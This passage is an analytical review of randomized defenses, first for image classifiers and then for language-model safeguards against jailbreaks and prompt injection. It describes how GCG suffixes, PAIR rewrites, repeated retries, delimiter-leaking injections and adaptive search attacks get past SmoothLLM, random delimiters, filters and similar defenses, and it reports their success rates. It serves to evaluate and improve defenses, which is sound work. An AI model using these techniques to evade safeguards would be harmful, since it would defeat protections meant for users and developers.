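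Testers can quickly measure how often adversarial examples fool a randomized defense by saving the finished examples and running the defense on each of them many times. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) reports that this took 27 seconds per image for one defense, compared with 13 minutes for a standard evaluation. It also reports that checking each example only once gives very noisy estimates. In its tests, rechecking examples from an existing attack gave substantially higher robust accuracy than originally reported. One possible reason is that some attacks count an image as misclassified as soon as any random draw gives the wrong label, which in effect gives the attacker many attempts.

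### When a failed attempt costs something

A low success rate per query protects a system if attackers can't easily repeat their attempts. Someone wearing an adversarial pattern at an automated passport gate may get only one try before a guard steps in, while a spammer can send thousands of emails.

Suppose success is worth 100 to the attacker. If a third of attempts succeed, an attempt is worth making only if it costs less than about 33. Against a network that the attacker is sure to fool, the limit is 100. Retrying doesn't change these limits as long as the attacker pays the full cost each time.

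The deterrent weakens if the attacker bears most of the cost only once. In Biggio and colleagues' example, a spammer gives up because altering an email costs 3 and offers an even chance of gaining 5. But suppose the 3 covers rewriting the email, further copies are free, and the filter makes a new random draw for each copy. With two copies, the chance that at least one gets through is 75%. Even if the spammer can gain only once, the expected gain is then 3.75, which exceeds the cost and makes the attack worthwhile.

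A failed attempt may also expose the attacker. A malware detector that catches a program can block whoever sent it. But when a road-sign classifier correctly labels an altered stop sign, its output gives no sign of an attack, so its operator can't limit the number of failed attempts.

Sharad and colleagues' formal definition of security allows the attacker to submit only one altered version of each original image. They set this limit to exclude attackers who raise their success rate by repeatedly submitting almost the same sample. They also suggested that randomized classifiers might be safe against white-box attackers in applications that limit the size of the changes or force attackers to work in real time.

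### Replacing fresh noise with fixed noise

Using the same random draw every time stops an attacker from gaining by resubmitting the same image, but it may make the image easier to attack. Lucas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by resetting the random seed before every prediction, so that a defense always used the same noise. They ran PGD against the random and fixed versions.

One defense, which adds noise to an image and then adjusts the result to look more like the training data, was almost equally robust with fresh noise and with fixed noise. For the diffusion purifier DiffPure, accuracy under attack fell from 88% with fresh noise to 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised it to 83%, and using three did as well as fresh noise.

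Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising, because the version with one fixed noise pattern kept 76% of the random version's robust accuracy. But fixing the noise raised the error rate from 12% to 33%, which suggests that the randomness contributes substantially too.

The figures for two and three patterns are also suspiciously high. Suppose each pattern gives 67% accuracy when used alone. An attacker who targets one of two patterns then succeeds half the time on 33% of images, so accuracy can't exceed 83.5%. With three patterns, the limit is 89%. The measured 83% and 88% are almost at these limits, which a defense can reach only if no single change to an image works against two patterns at once. That is implausible, since DiffPure mislabels about one image in ten without any attack, and probably mislabels many of those under several patterns. More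 likely, the changing noise weakened PGD, as it did with the random transformations.

Stronger attacks give a different picture. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* tested a similar purifier against attackers who knew different parts of the noise:

| Noise the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 47.3 |
| Only the noise added at the start | 45.4 |
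| Only the noise drawn during removal | 35.3 |
| All of it | 16.8 |

Here the purifier kept only 36% of its robust accuracy when the attacker knew all the noise. A longer attack with more averaging reduced the first figure to 41.0%, but a large gap remained. Lucas and colleagues describe the starting noise as DiffPure's only random part. If their fixed version still drew new noise during removal, that might explain part of the difference between the two studies.

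Denoising does provide some protection even when the attacker knows all the noise. Liu and Wei found that accuracy against such an attacker rose from 0.1% with 10 steps of added noise to 23.7% with 100 steps and 35.3% with 150. But the evidence doesn't show that denoising provides most of DiffPure's robustness. Much of the protection against a single attempt appears to come from hidden noise, and retries can reduce the protection from hidden noise.

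### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, adds different Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies every copy with the same network and returns the most common label. It can decline to answer if no label has a clear enough lead. The method does not rely on the noise being unpredictable to the attacker.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let $p$ be the probability that the network labels a noisy copy correctly, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise. An attacker who moves the image a straight-line distance $r$ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $r$. The worst case is a flat decision boundary directly across the attacker's path, which lowers the probability of a correct label to

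$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The correct label keeps its majority as long as this probability is above one half, which is true for every $r$ smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

This is the certified radius, within which no existing or future attack can change the majority label. Robust accuracy under a tested attack doesn't provide this guarantee, because a different attack could still succeed.

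With $\sigma = 0.5$ on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, a network that labels 90% of noisy copies correctly has a certified radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. At 99% the radius is 1.16. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74, and certifying that distance with the same noise would require the network to label about 99.975% of noisy copies correctly.

The defender has to estimate $p$ from a sample. If the network labels all of 100 noisy copies correctly, the defender can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/100} \approx 0.933$, which gives a radius of 0.75. With 100,000 copies, all labeled correctly, the radius is about 1.9. A large certified radius therefore takes a lot of computation, even if the network never makes a mistake on the sample.

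### One draw or a vote

Retries affect an attacker's chance of success very differently against a single draw than against a vote over many draws. The table shows the chance of at least one success, calculated for two classes and a vote of 101 copies.

| Chance that one noisy copy gets the wrong label | Single draw, 1 submission | Single draw, 10 submissions | Vote, 1 submission | Vote, 10 submissions |
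|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 40% | 99% | 2% | 18% |
| 60% | 60% | over 99.9% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Voting protects only the images on which most draws are correct. An input that fools a third of the draws is useful to an attacker facing a single draw, but an attacker facing a vote needs one that fools more than half. If such an input exists, voting weakens the defense, as Gao and colleagues' experiments with noise also suggested.

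A vote over enough copies gives nearly the same answer each time, so it behaves like a deterministic classifier. Lucas and colleagues found that random and fixed versions of smoothing were equally robust to PGD once each vote used about five copies. They attribute smoothing's measured robustness to combining many answers and conclude that randomness adds nothing.

They also tested repeated attempts against smoothing. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image, grouped the answers into votes and calculated how often a vote would be wrong. When the same image was submitted repeatedly, drawing fresh noise each time was less robust than reusing fixed noise at every vote size they tried, including the usual 100 copies. The test images had no adversarial changes, so the errors came only from close votes where the noise happened to change the result. An attacker could make more votes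 close by first moving images toward the decision boundary.

If the noise is fixed and the attacker knows the patterns, however, the certificate no longer holds, because the attacker can look for a change that fools the classifier under most of those patterns. Lucas and colleagues could not exploit this with PGD in their tests. Keeping a guarantee while reusing draws may take a huge number of them, such as the 87 million that Ahmadi and colleagues' theorem required in the CIFAR-10 example.

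Voting also takes more computation, since smoothing with 100 copies runs the network 100 times per query. A defender who chooses a randomized ensemble to save computation loses that saving if they use voting to solve the retry problem.

### Noise against attackers who can only send queries

Fresh randomness helps more clearly against black-box attackers who have to estimate gradients from the system's answers. Such an attacker sends an image, sends it again with a small change, and compares the scores. Random noise can hide the difference between them.

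For example, suppose a small change raises a score by 0.001, and each answer contains noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The difference between two answers then has a standard deviation of 0.014, or 14 times the signal. Averaging 800 pairs of answers reduces the noise to half the signal. If the attacker made the change ten times as large, the signal would also be ten times as large and 8 pairs would be enough, provided the score kept changing at the same rate over the longer distance.

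Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analyzed this contest for a defense that adds Gaussian noise to every query. If the defender's noise has size $\nu$ and the attacker's test changes have size $\mu$, their upper bound on the number of queries grows in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{\nu}{\mu} + \frac{\sqrt{2}}{2}\right)^2.$$

The upper bound on the number of queries is about 6 times as high as with no noise when the two sizes are equal, and 65 times as high when the defender's noise is five times as large. An upper bound doesn't prove that a clever attacker needs that many queries.

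In experiments by Qin and colleagues, noise of 0.01 almost never stopped an attack that used test changes of the same size. But attackers can't keep increasing the size of their changes. On ImageNet, raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rates of two attacks from about 5% to 23% and 26%. The defender therefore wants noise larger than the largest change that is still useful to the attacker. Since that much noise also hurts ordinary accuracy, they retrained the network on noisy images. Adding random noise to an adversarially trained network improved its robust accuracy by up to 23.1% against Square, a strong query attack.

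They deliberately use only one noisy copy per query, because a majority vote would give the attacker a cleaner signal for estimating the gradient. But retries are more useful against a single draw than against a vote, so a defender has to choose between making retries less useful and making the gradient harder to estimate.

An attacker can respond to the randomness by sending the same image several times and averaging the answers. Qin and colleagues argue that this has limited effect. Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, similarly found that adding noise to the output scores still greatly reduced the success of a black-box attack that averaged repeated answers and ran for twice as many steps. But a white-box attacker overcame this defense by averaging a small number of samples.

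Khan and colleagues also argue that averaging can't remove all the error, because the attack takes the logarithm of noisy scores. But if the noise has a mean of zero, an attacker can average the scores before taking the logarithm, and the error then shrinks toward zero as the number of queries grows. The main obstacle is the number of queries this takes.

Some attackers see only the label. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) introduced an attack for this case that repeats three steps:

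1. It searches between the original image and a misclassified one for a point on the decision boundary.
2. It sends many slightly changed versions of that point and uses their labels to estimate which way the boundary faces.
3. It moves in that direction and searches again for a boundary point closer to the original.

With enough queries, the attack did about as well as white-box attacks against three defenses, one of which randomized its inputs. That defense takes a vote over random points near the image, so its answers are fairly stable.

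Noisier answers are harder to handle, because one wrong label can send the boundary search in the wrong direction. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) tested HopSkipJump on handwritten digits while randomly changing some of the labels the classifier returned. With 5% of labels changed, the median perturbation it needed was nearly four times as large. Repeating each query three times and taking the majority label worked fairly well at 5%, but at 10% the perturbations were still twice as large as without noise.

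They then built PopSkipJump, which estimates how noisy the answers are near the current point and calculates how many queries it needs there. It found perturbations as small as before at both noise levels. With 5% of labels changed, it used about 1.35 times as many queries as HopSkipJump. The increase is small because, by their formula for the direction step, flipping a share $\epsilon$ of the answers multiplies the number of queries by $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$, which is 1.23 for 5% and 25 for 40%.

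PopSkipJump also worked against added Gaussian noise, random cropping and resizing, and a network that randomly switched off some of its units. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that these defenses add almost no robustness to label-only attacks. That is true if the attacker can make unlimited queries, but at high noise levels the attack could need a million queries per image. This took one to a few minutes on the researchers' own computer. An attacker limited to 1,000 queries a day would need nearly three years.

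An attacker can therefore recover the signal by averaging over repeated queries, so noise protects the system only if something limits the number of queries. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box* (2021) claims only that noise too small to stop white-box attacks can still hinder query attacks. Such noise gives no comparable protection against an attacker who prepares the image on surrogate models, because that attacker doesn't need the target's outputs to estimate a gradient.

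### Tying the draw to the image or the account

A defender could try to keep the randomness but prevent retries by calculating each draw from the image and a secret key. The same image would then always get the same network, and an attacker without the key couldn't predict which one. No direct test of this defense for randomized ensembles has turned up, but its main limits are easy to work out.

An attacker can change one pixel by a single level and get a new draw. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so there are thousands of such variants, and most of them will still fool the same networks. The original calculation then applies again, giving a success rate of 87% over five variants. Rounding the pixel values before calculating the draw would stop most tiny changes from affecting it, but the attacker can make slightly larger changes or change a value close to a rounding threshold. Query attacks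 remain nearly as effective, because they can average over many slightly different images instead of repeating one.

If the network is drawn once per user account, resubmitting the same image doesn't help an attacker, because every image from that account goes to the same network. But the attacker can then learn which network it is by sending ordinary images on which the networks disagree. Even without knowing the network, an attacker who has three images, each of which fools a different one of three networks, will succeed within three attempts. With a fresh draw for each attempt, the chance of succeeding within three attempts would be only about 70%.

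In pool A, assigning half the accounts to each network gives an average risk of (0.50 + 0.55)/2 = 0.525 once attackers know which network their account uses. That is lower than the 0.60 they can reach with unlimited retries against fresh draws, but higher than the 0.50 from giving everyone the better network. An attacker who can open new accounts can also keep opening them until one is assigned a network that the image fools.

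The defender might instead try to detect repeated attempts. Some systems store past queries and flag long runs of similar images, which both retries and gradient estimation tend to produce. Qin and colleagues point out that attackers can space out their queries, forcing the defender to store and search a long history. Attackers can also spread their attempts over several identities. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), which models retries against language-model services, finds that retries erase the defender's advantage unless the service can link the attempts or make each one costly.

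## Randomized safeguards for language models

Companies that offer language models over the internet also face attackers who can retry with little effort, and several research groups have proposed randomized safeguards for these models. The two main kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get the model to do something its developer wants it to refuse, such as explaining how to build a bomb. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in text that the model will read while working for the user, such as a web page or an email, to try to make it act against the user's interests. If the model can send messages or delete files, an injection can leak or destroy private data.

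Attacks on language-model safeguards have no perturbation budget, because the attacker may write any text. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) nevertheless treat them as the same problem that researchers have studied in images for a decade. They argue that tests of language-model safeguards are now worse than tests of image defenses were ten years ago, because most of the current tests reuse a fixed list of old attacks.

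### Voting over altered copies of a prompt

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted randomized smoothing to text. The paper studied GCG, an attack that searches for a suffix, a string of odd-looking characters added to the end of a harmful request, that makes the model comply. GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% to Llama 2, both open models. But randomly changing a tenth of a suffix's characters usually stopped it from working.

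SmoothLLM uses this fragility as follows:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt and randomly change a share $q$ of the characters in each, by inserting new characters, swapping some for others or overwriting one continuous stretch.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Have a judge, such as a second model or a search for telltale phrases, mark each response as harmful or harmless.
4. Take a vote. The harmful side wins only if it has more than half of the responses.
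5. Return one response, chosen at random from the winning side.

Swapping 10% of the characters in just two copies of the prompt cut GCG's success rate to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. With swaps and more than six copies, the rate fell below 1% on both models.

The last step is a little odd, because the system returns a harmful response whenever harmful responses win the vote. A defender with a reliable judge could discard every harmful response and would hardly need the vote.

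### The guarantee and its assumption

SmoothLLM also comes with a guarantee, which rests on an assumption about the attack. Robey and colleagues call a suffix $k$-unstable if it stops working exactly when at least $k$ of its characters have changed. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the random changes to one copy alter the suffix in at least $k$ places. The copies are independent, so the probability that the harmless side wins the vote is

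$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

In their Llama 2 experiments, the average prompt had 168 characters, of which 95 belonged to the suffix. Swapping 10% of the characters changes 16 of them, and about nine of those fall in the suffix. With an alphabet of 100 characters, the formula gives these results:

| Changes needed to break the suffix ($k$) | One copy is harmless | Ten copies vote harmless |
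|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.1% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 78% | 99% |
| 10 | 39% | 34% |

In the last row, most copies still contain a working attack, so ten copies stop it less often than one would. In the middle row, a single submission succeeds only about 1% of the time, but 100 submissions give the attacker about a 65% chance of at least one success. GCG already runs the model about 256,000 times to produce one suffix, usually on the attacker's own copy, so another hundred queries add little work, though they could be noticed if someone is watching the account.

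This guarantee is much weaker than a certified radius for an image because it depends on $k$, a property of the attacker's suffix. The defender can't know $k$ in advance, and an attacker can search for a suffix with a higher $k$.

### Where SmoothLLM weakened

PAIR, an attack that needs no suffix, has a second language model rewrite the harmful request in ordinary language until the target complies. Its prompts work because of their meaning, which a few wrong letters usually don't obscure. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29. The average reduction across four models was 60%, compared with 32% for the next best defense Robey and colleagues tried, which rejects improbable-looking text.

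Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. Because SmoothLLM has no usable gradient, they built a differentiable surrogate that applies the smoothing to tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes. They ran GCG on the surrogate and tested the resulting suffixes on the real defense. These suffixes worked no better than ones made for the undefended model, which they count in SmoothLLM's favor. The result is at least as good a reason to doubt the attack, given the history of image defenses. The averaged attack on BAT pairs had also gained almost nothing from knowing about the second network, but two groups later found attacks that benefited from that knowledge. A more natural test would start from prompts like PAIR's, which already survive many character changes, and improve them using the defended system's own answers.

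The character changes also reduce accuracy on harmless prompts. With 20 copies and 5% of characters altered, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%, and Vicuna's fell from 77.4% to 71.9%. Heavier changes also make it harder to measure how often jailbreaks succeed. The model often replied that the question made no sense, and some automatic judges count that reply as a successful jailbreak.

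To recover the lost accuracy, Robey and colleagues propose a variant that returns the model's answer to the original prompt unless every copy produces a harmful response. They report about the same robustness to GCG and PAIR. It is hard to see how the rule as stated could achieve this, because it returns the harmful answer when a suffix works on the original prompt but fails on the copies.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes the trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance as unfavorable for character-level changes, and proposes changes that keep the prompt's meaning. Other designs mask random words or replace them with synonyms. Rewording should stop attacks that depend on exact phrasing, but it may well fail against those that depend on meaning, such as a persuasive cover story, because it preserves that meaning.

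### Drawing a model at random

The second family of safeguards is closer to the randomized ensemble, because the system chooses one of its components at random. *Jailbreaker in Jail* (Chen, Paliwal and Yan, 2023) applies moving target defense to eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and several versions of Llama 2. The system sends each prompt to all eight, scores every response for quality and toxicity, discards those below a threshold, and returns one of the rest at random.

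They tested the system on four adversarial prompts. One prompt drew a harmful answer from three of the eight models, two others each drew one from a single model, and the fourth drew none. The system itself gave no harmful answers, and the paper's headline result is a fall in attack success from 37.5% to 0%.

The 37.5% figure means that three of the eight models failed on the worst prompt. There were only five failures across the four prompts, so at least three models never failed. A defender who always used one of those three would also have scored 0%. In the combined system, the safety comes from the filter, which removes the harmful answers before the random draw. Drawing at random can then add variety to the answers but not much security, and it doesn't save computation because all eight models have already run. Chen and colleagues did not try an attack designed to get a harmful answer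 past the scoring.

### Drawing the settings at random

Another design needs fewer resources because it keeps one model and varies how it runs. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its decoding settings control how it picks one. The temperature, for example, sets how random the pick is, and other settings limit it to the most likely tokens. *FlexLLM* (Chen, Guo and Yan, 2024) draws these settings at random for each query, along with a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's text. It selects the options for both in advance by testing them on harmful requests.

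They used five open models with about 7 billion parameters each and four attacks, including GCG and PAIR. The attack prompts came from an earlier study, which had made them without this defense in mind. Besides the full defense, the paper reports results for one fixed decoding setting and for a random setting on each run. These are the success rates in percent, averaged over the four attacks:

| Model | One fixed setting | Random setting | Full defense |
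|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 50.5 | 49.0 | 14.5 |
| Vicuna | 11.5 | 13.0 | 2.5 |
| Falcon | 10.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Guanaco | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

On four of the five models, random settings did about as well as a fixed setting. The full defense's benefit on those models must therefore come mostly from which settings and system prompts it uses, and a defender could choose good ones once and keep them.

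The paper claims to cut attack success "from 74% to as low as 0%", but the 74% seems to come from a rival defense that made one model easier to attack. With no defense, the same attack had succeeded only 10% of the time. The algorithm as printed also gives less weight to settings that made the model refuse harmful requests, when a safeguard should give them more.

A separate test, against attackers who choose the most favorable decoding settings, lists the defense's four success rates on Dolphin as 32%, 10%, 16% and 0%. The main results list the same numbers in the same order but for different attacks, so someone probably copied the column without rearranging it.

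Chen and colleagues report an adaptive attack in which the attacker tells the model to avoid the apology that the setup phase checks for. They ran it with GCG and AutoDAN on Llama 2, and it never succeeded. But neither attack had succeeded on Llama 2 without a defense either, so the test could not have shown a weakness in the defense.

### Random delimiters

Applications often mark off untrusted text with delimiters, such as brackets, and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. An attacker who knows the closing delimiter can include it in the text, so that whatever follows seems to come from the application. In *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) respond by choosing the delimiters at random for each request, a method they call polymorphic prompt assembling.

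The defense's delimiters were developed from 100 initial pairs. The 20 that best resisted a set of strong injections were kept, and a language model invented variations on them over several rounds, which gave 84 pairs. Long rows of ordinary symbols with explicit labels for the beginning and end worked best, while emoji worked poorly. The defense adds 0.06 milliseconds to each request. In tests with 1,200 injections of 12 types, 8.17% of the attacks succeeded on Llama 3, 4.28% on DeepSeek-V3 and just under 2% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

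Wang and colleagues also consider a white-box attacker who knows the whole list but not the current draw. If there are $n$ pairs, and an injection that guesses wrong still works with average probability $\bar P$, they put the attacker's chance at

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar P.$$

With 84 pairs and $\bar P$ at 5%, the formula gives about 6.1%. Only the first term, 1.2 points, comes from guessing the delimiter. A longer list could remove that part, but the rest comes from injections that work whatever the delimiter is, which hiding the draw doesn't prevent. The formula also assumes that an injection can match only one pair. If it could match $j$ pairs, the first term would be $j/n$. MTDeep's list of attacks similarly left out joint perturbations.

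The reported success rates come from prepared injections, so they don't test the formula. Against a fixed set of injections, a random draw can't beat the best pair on the list. Randomness can help only against an attacker who learns which delimiter the system uses and exploits it.

A model can leak its delimiters by repeating them in an answer. If the list has only 84 pairs, an attacker can keep using a leaked pair until it comes up again. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, therefore generate a new pair for every request from the time, a session number and a random value. This makes a leaked pair useless for later requests and guessing one practically impossible. However, injections that asked the model to repeat its delimiters still obtained them every time.

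Dorzhiev and Liu compared the two versions on 16 prepared payloads, most of them injections. On Llama 3.3, the strongest payload succeeded in 88 of 100 runs with the fixed list and 38 of 100 with fresh delimiters. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 45 and 38, a difference that could be due to chance.

Unpredictability may not explain the improvement on Llama. The injected text was the same in every run and wasn't aimed at any particular delimiter, so it could not have exploited a predictable one. The new delimiters are also long and explicitly labeled, features Wang and colleagues had found to work well. One fixed pair in the same style might have worked as well as the fresh ones, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

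The 88% is also far above the 8.17% that Wang and colleagues reported for the same model with the same list. The strongest injection was newer than their tests, but one of the older types, which splits its instructions into pieces, succeeded in 26 of 30 runs. An average over many kinds of injection hides the few that nearly always work, which are the ones an attacker will use.

### What adaptive attackers achieved

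None of these tests of random safeguards involved a strong adaptive attack. Nasr and colleagues carried out such attacks on 12 other safeguards, none of which draws a model, prompt or setting at random. In each round, their attack proposes several texts, scores how close each came to success, keeps the better ones and tries variations on them. One version trains a language model to write the attacks, and another evolves them by mutation and selection. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

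Most of the 12 safeguards had reported attack success rates close to zero, but in the new tests most failed more than 90% of the time. One safeguard restates the user's task, and another marks off text with special symbols. They had let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of injections, but both let through over 95% under the search attack. The attack success rate against a model trained to resist injections rose from 2% to 96%.

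Four of the safeguards were filters, separate classifiers that check text for signs of an attack. Three failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past combinations of several safeguards.

Two other defenses depend on a secret, as random safeguards do. MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a hidden harmless task in place of the user's request. If the model takes the same action in both runs, the instruction probably came from the untrusted text, not the user. Attackers who knew the whole method succeeded 95% of the time, and those who knew nothing about MELON still succeeded 76% of the time, so secrecy lowered the success rate by only about 19 points. Data Sentinel hides a key in a test prompt and checks whether the model can still repeat it after reading the untrusted text. Attackers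 got around this in every case tested by redefining the user's task so that the model still seemed to be following it.

Nasr and colleagues saw the same kinds of attack work with and without safeguards that only change the prompt. If the same attacks succeed whatever the prompt, choosing among such prompts at random should help very little. This is an inference, because none of these studies ran the attack on a random choice of prompts, and their results don't prove that random safeguards would fail too.

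### One filter at random or all three

Defenders can instead run several filters on each prompt and block it if any of them flags it, as in the veto rule from the malware tests. Most of the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested are small, so running three takes little compute compared with running the language model. This removes the main advantage of a randomized ensemble, which is that only one member has to run.

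Suppose each of three filters misses 10% of attacks and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless prompts. The table shows how many attacks get through if the filters miss attacks independently, if 6% of attacks fool all three and each filter misses another 4% that the other two catch, and if all three miss the same attacks. For ten attempts, the attacker resends the same text and the system picks a filter at random each time.

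| Misses | Random filter, 1 attempt | Random filter, 10 attempts | All three, any alarm blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Partly shared | 10% | 17.8% | 6% |
| Fully shared | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Running all three filters never blocks fewer attacks than running one chosen at random, and the attacker gains nothing by resending a text if each filter always gives the same answer to it. The disadvantage, as with malware, is more false refusals. A randomly chosen filter blocks 2% of harmless prompts, while all three together block $1-0.98^3 = 5.9\%$ if their false alarms are independent. On a service that gets a million harmless prompts a day, that is about 59,000 wrong refusals instead of 20,000.

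A fair comparison would make the false refusal rates equal. To bring the combined rate down to 2%, each filter could block only about 0.7% of harmless prompts, so it would have to be more lenient and would miss more attacks. If each filter's miss rate doubled to 20%, the three together would still let through only 0.8% of attacks if their misses were independent, but 20% if their misses were fully shared. In the fully shared case, the random filter is better because it lets through 10%. Any one of the three original filters used alone would do just as well as the random filter, with the same 10% miss rate and 2% false refusal rate.

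Real filters differ in quality, which changes the comparison. Dorzhiev and Liu ran three public filters on 15 injections and 20 harmless inputs:

| Defense | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Prompt Guard | 4 of 15 | 0 of 20 |
| Protect AI | 1 of 15 | 0 of 20 |
| Deepset | 0 of 15 | 6 of 20 |
| Random filter (calculated) | 11% | 10% |
| All three (calculated) | 0% | 30% |

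Here the random filter blocks fewer attacks than the Protect AI filter and produces more false refusals. Using all three filters together blocks every attack on the list, but Deepset alone does too, with the same 30% rate of false refusals. The best choice is probably Protect AI, perhaps together with Meta's filter, which adds no false refusals on these inputs. The samples are very small, though, and zero false refusals in 20 inputs is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%.

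The list of injections was also fixed in advance. A Protect AI detector missed only one of these 15 injections, but it failed more than 90% of the time under Nasr and colleagues' search attack. The three filters' misses may be roughly independent on old attacks that nobody aimed at them. An attacker who can test texts against all three will look for ones that they all miss, so the lower rows of the first table are more realistic for that attacker. How much more realistic depends on how many such texts exist, which these studies don't measure for the three filters.

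### What carries over from image classifiers

Text doesn't allow the small steps that PGD takes with images, because there is nothing halfway between two words, and a small change in wording can change the model's behavior a lot. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on text unreliable. On a selected set of safeguards and tasks, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants as a group succeeded every time. With images, algorithms find better attacks than people do. Surviving an automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language-model safeguard than surviving a well-run PGD attack is for an image classifier.

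There is also evidence that hiding the gradient gives a language model only limited protection. The search attack works from scores, and some of the human participants saw little beyond the system's output. Such attackers might also be able to average out a safeguard's random draws, though this is only an inference. PopSkipJump averaged out such randomness in image classifiers by repeating queries, and a search over prompts could likewise score each candidate on several draws.

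A jailbreaker may need only one harmful answer, and one obeyed instruction may be enough to leak a user's files. Dorzhiev and Liu sent the same injection 100 times with a new random draw each time, which allows a rough estimate of how retries add up. With fresh delimiters, the injection succeeded 38% of the time. If the runs are independent, at least one of three attempts succeeds with probability $1-0.62^3 = 76\%$, and at least one of five with probability 91%. The safeguard cut the success rate of a single attempt by more than half, but it reduced the attacker's chance of succeeding within five attempts only from nearly 100% to 91%.

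Ordinary language models have this weakness even without a random safeguard. Unless the operator turns randomness off, the model samples its words at random, so a request it refuses once may get an answer on the tenth try.

Random safeguards might be more useful for language models than for systems such as road-sign readers, because a language-model provider can close an attacker's account. None of the tests of random safeguards described here measured that benefit. It applies mainly to jailbreaks, since someone who writes a prompt injection may have no account with the provider. A single planted web page can reach thousands of assistants, and the safeguard makes a new random draw each time one of them reads it. At a success rate of 1%, a page that 1,000 assistants read would take over about ten of them.

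Choosing a model at random helps only if a prompt that works on one model often fails on the others. The evidence on this is mixed. The four prompts in *Jailbreaker in Jail* worked on three, one, one and none of the eight chatbots, so in 2023 prompts of this kind often failed to transfer. Dorzhiev and Liu's strongest injection succeeded 88% and 45% of the time on two unrelated recent models when the delimiters came from the fixed list. They also cite a 2025 study in which 17 of 18 language models were vulnerable to direct prompt injection, though the same injection may not have worked on all 17. Jailbreaks hidden in images rarely transferred between models.

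All of these figures measure transfer that nobody had tried to improve. Attacks that weren't designed to transfer also transferred poorly between DVERGE networks, but ARC still found images that fooled most of the networks at once. The equivalent experiment for language models would be to search for one prompt that works on every model in a pool. Mixing models helps only if the attacker often can't fool all the members at once, and that condition applies to text as well as images. But text has no perturbation budget, so the attacker has far more inputs to choose from, and it seems likely that some of them work on every member.

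### Testing a randomized safeguard

The failures of image defenses and the gaps in these studies suggest how to test a random safeguard for a language model:

1. Publish the members of the pool and their probabilities, and check that the running system really uses them. MTDeep used a single network on the malware data without anyone having planned it.
2. Fix the random draw, tell the attacker what it is, and attack each member separately. For SmoothLLM, this means fixing the character changes in every copy.
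3. Restore the randomness and attack again, scoring each candidate text on many draws. Let the attacker use the system's answers, and include skilled people as well as automated attacks.
4. Search directly for texts that defeat every member. Start from the texts that defeated the most members in step 2.
5. Save the finished texts, run each one many times, and report how often it succeeds at least once in 1, 10 and 100 attempts.
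6. Compare the system with its best fixed member and with other ways of spending the same computation, at the same rate of false refusals.

The results of the second and third steps can be checked against each other. Suppose a system draws one of five system prompts with equal probability, and the attacker defeats one of them 90% of the time when it is fixed. The same texts must succeed against the random system at least 0.9 × 1/5 = 18% of the time. If the attack in the third step succeeds only 5% of the time, it is too weak. This check would have shown that the first tests of BAT were flawed.

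For the fifth step, the tester has to calculate the chance of success within $n$ attempts for each text separately, then report the average. If text $i$ succeeds with probability $s_i$ on each attempt, its chance is $1-(1-s_i)^n$. The number of runs also matters. One of Dorzhiev and Liu's injections failed in all 100 runs with fresh delimiters, but that result is still compatible with a true success rate of 3.7% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker with 50 attempts would succeed about 85% of the time.

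Equal computation in the last step means something different for each design. SmoothLLM with ten copies runs the model ten times, so its baseline is a single run plus checking that uses as much computation as the other nine runs. The system in *Jailbreaker in Jail* should be compared with the best of its eight models, with the same filter on its answers. Random delimiters add almost no computation, so the right baseline is one good fixed delimiter, tested both before and after the attacker learns it.
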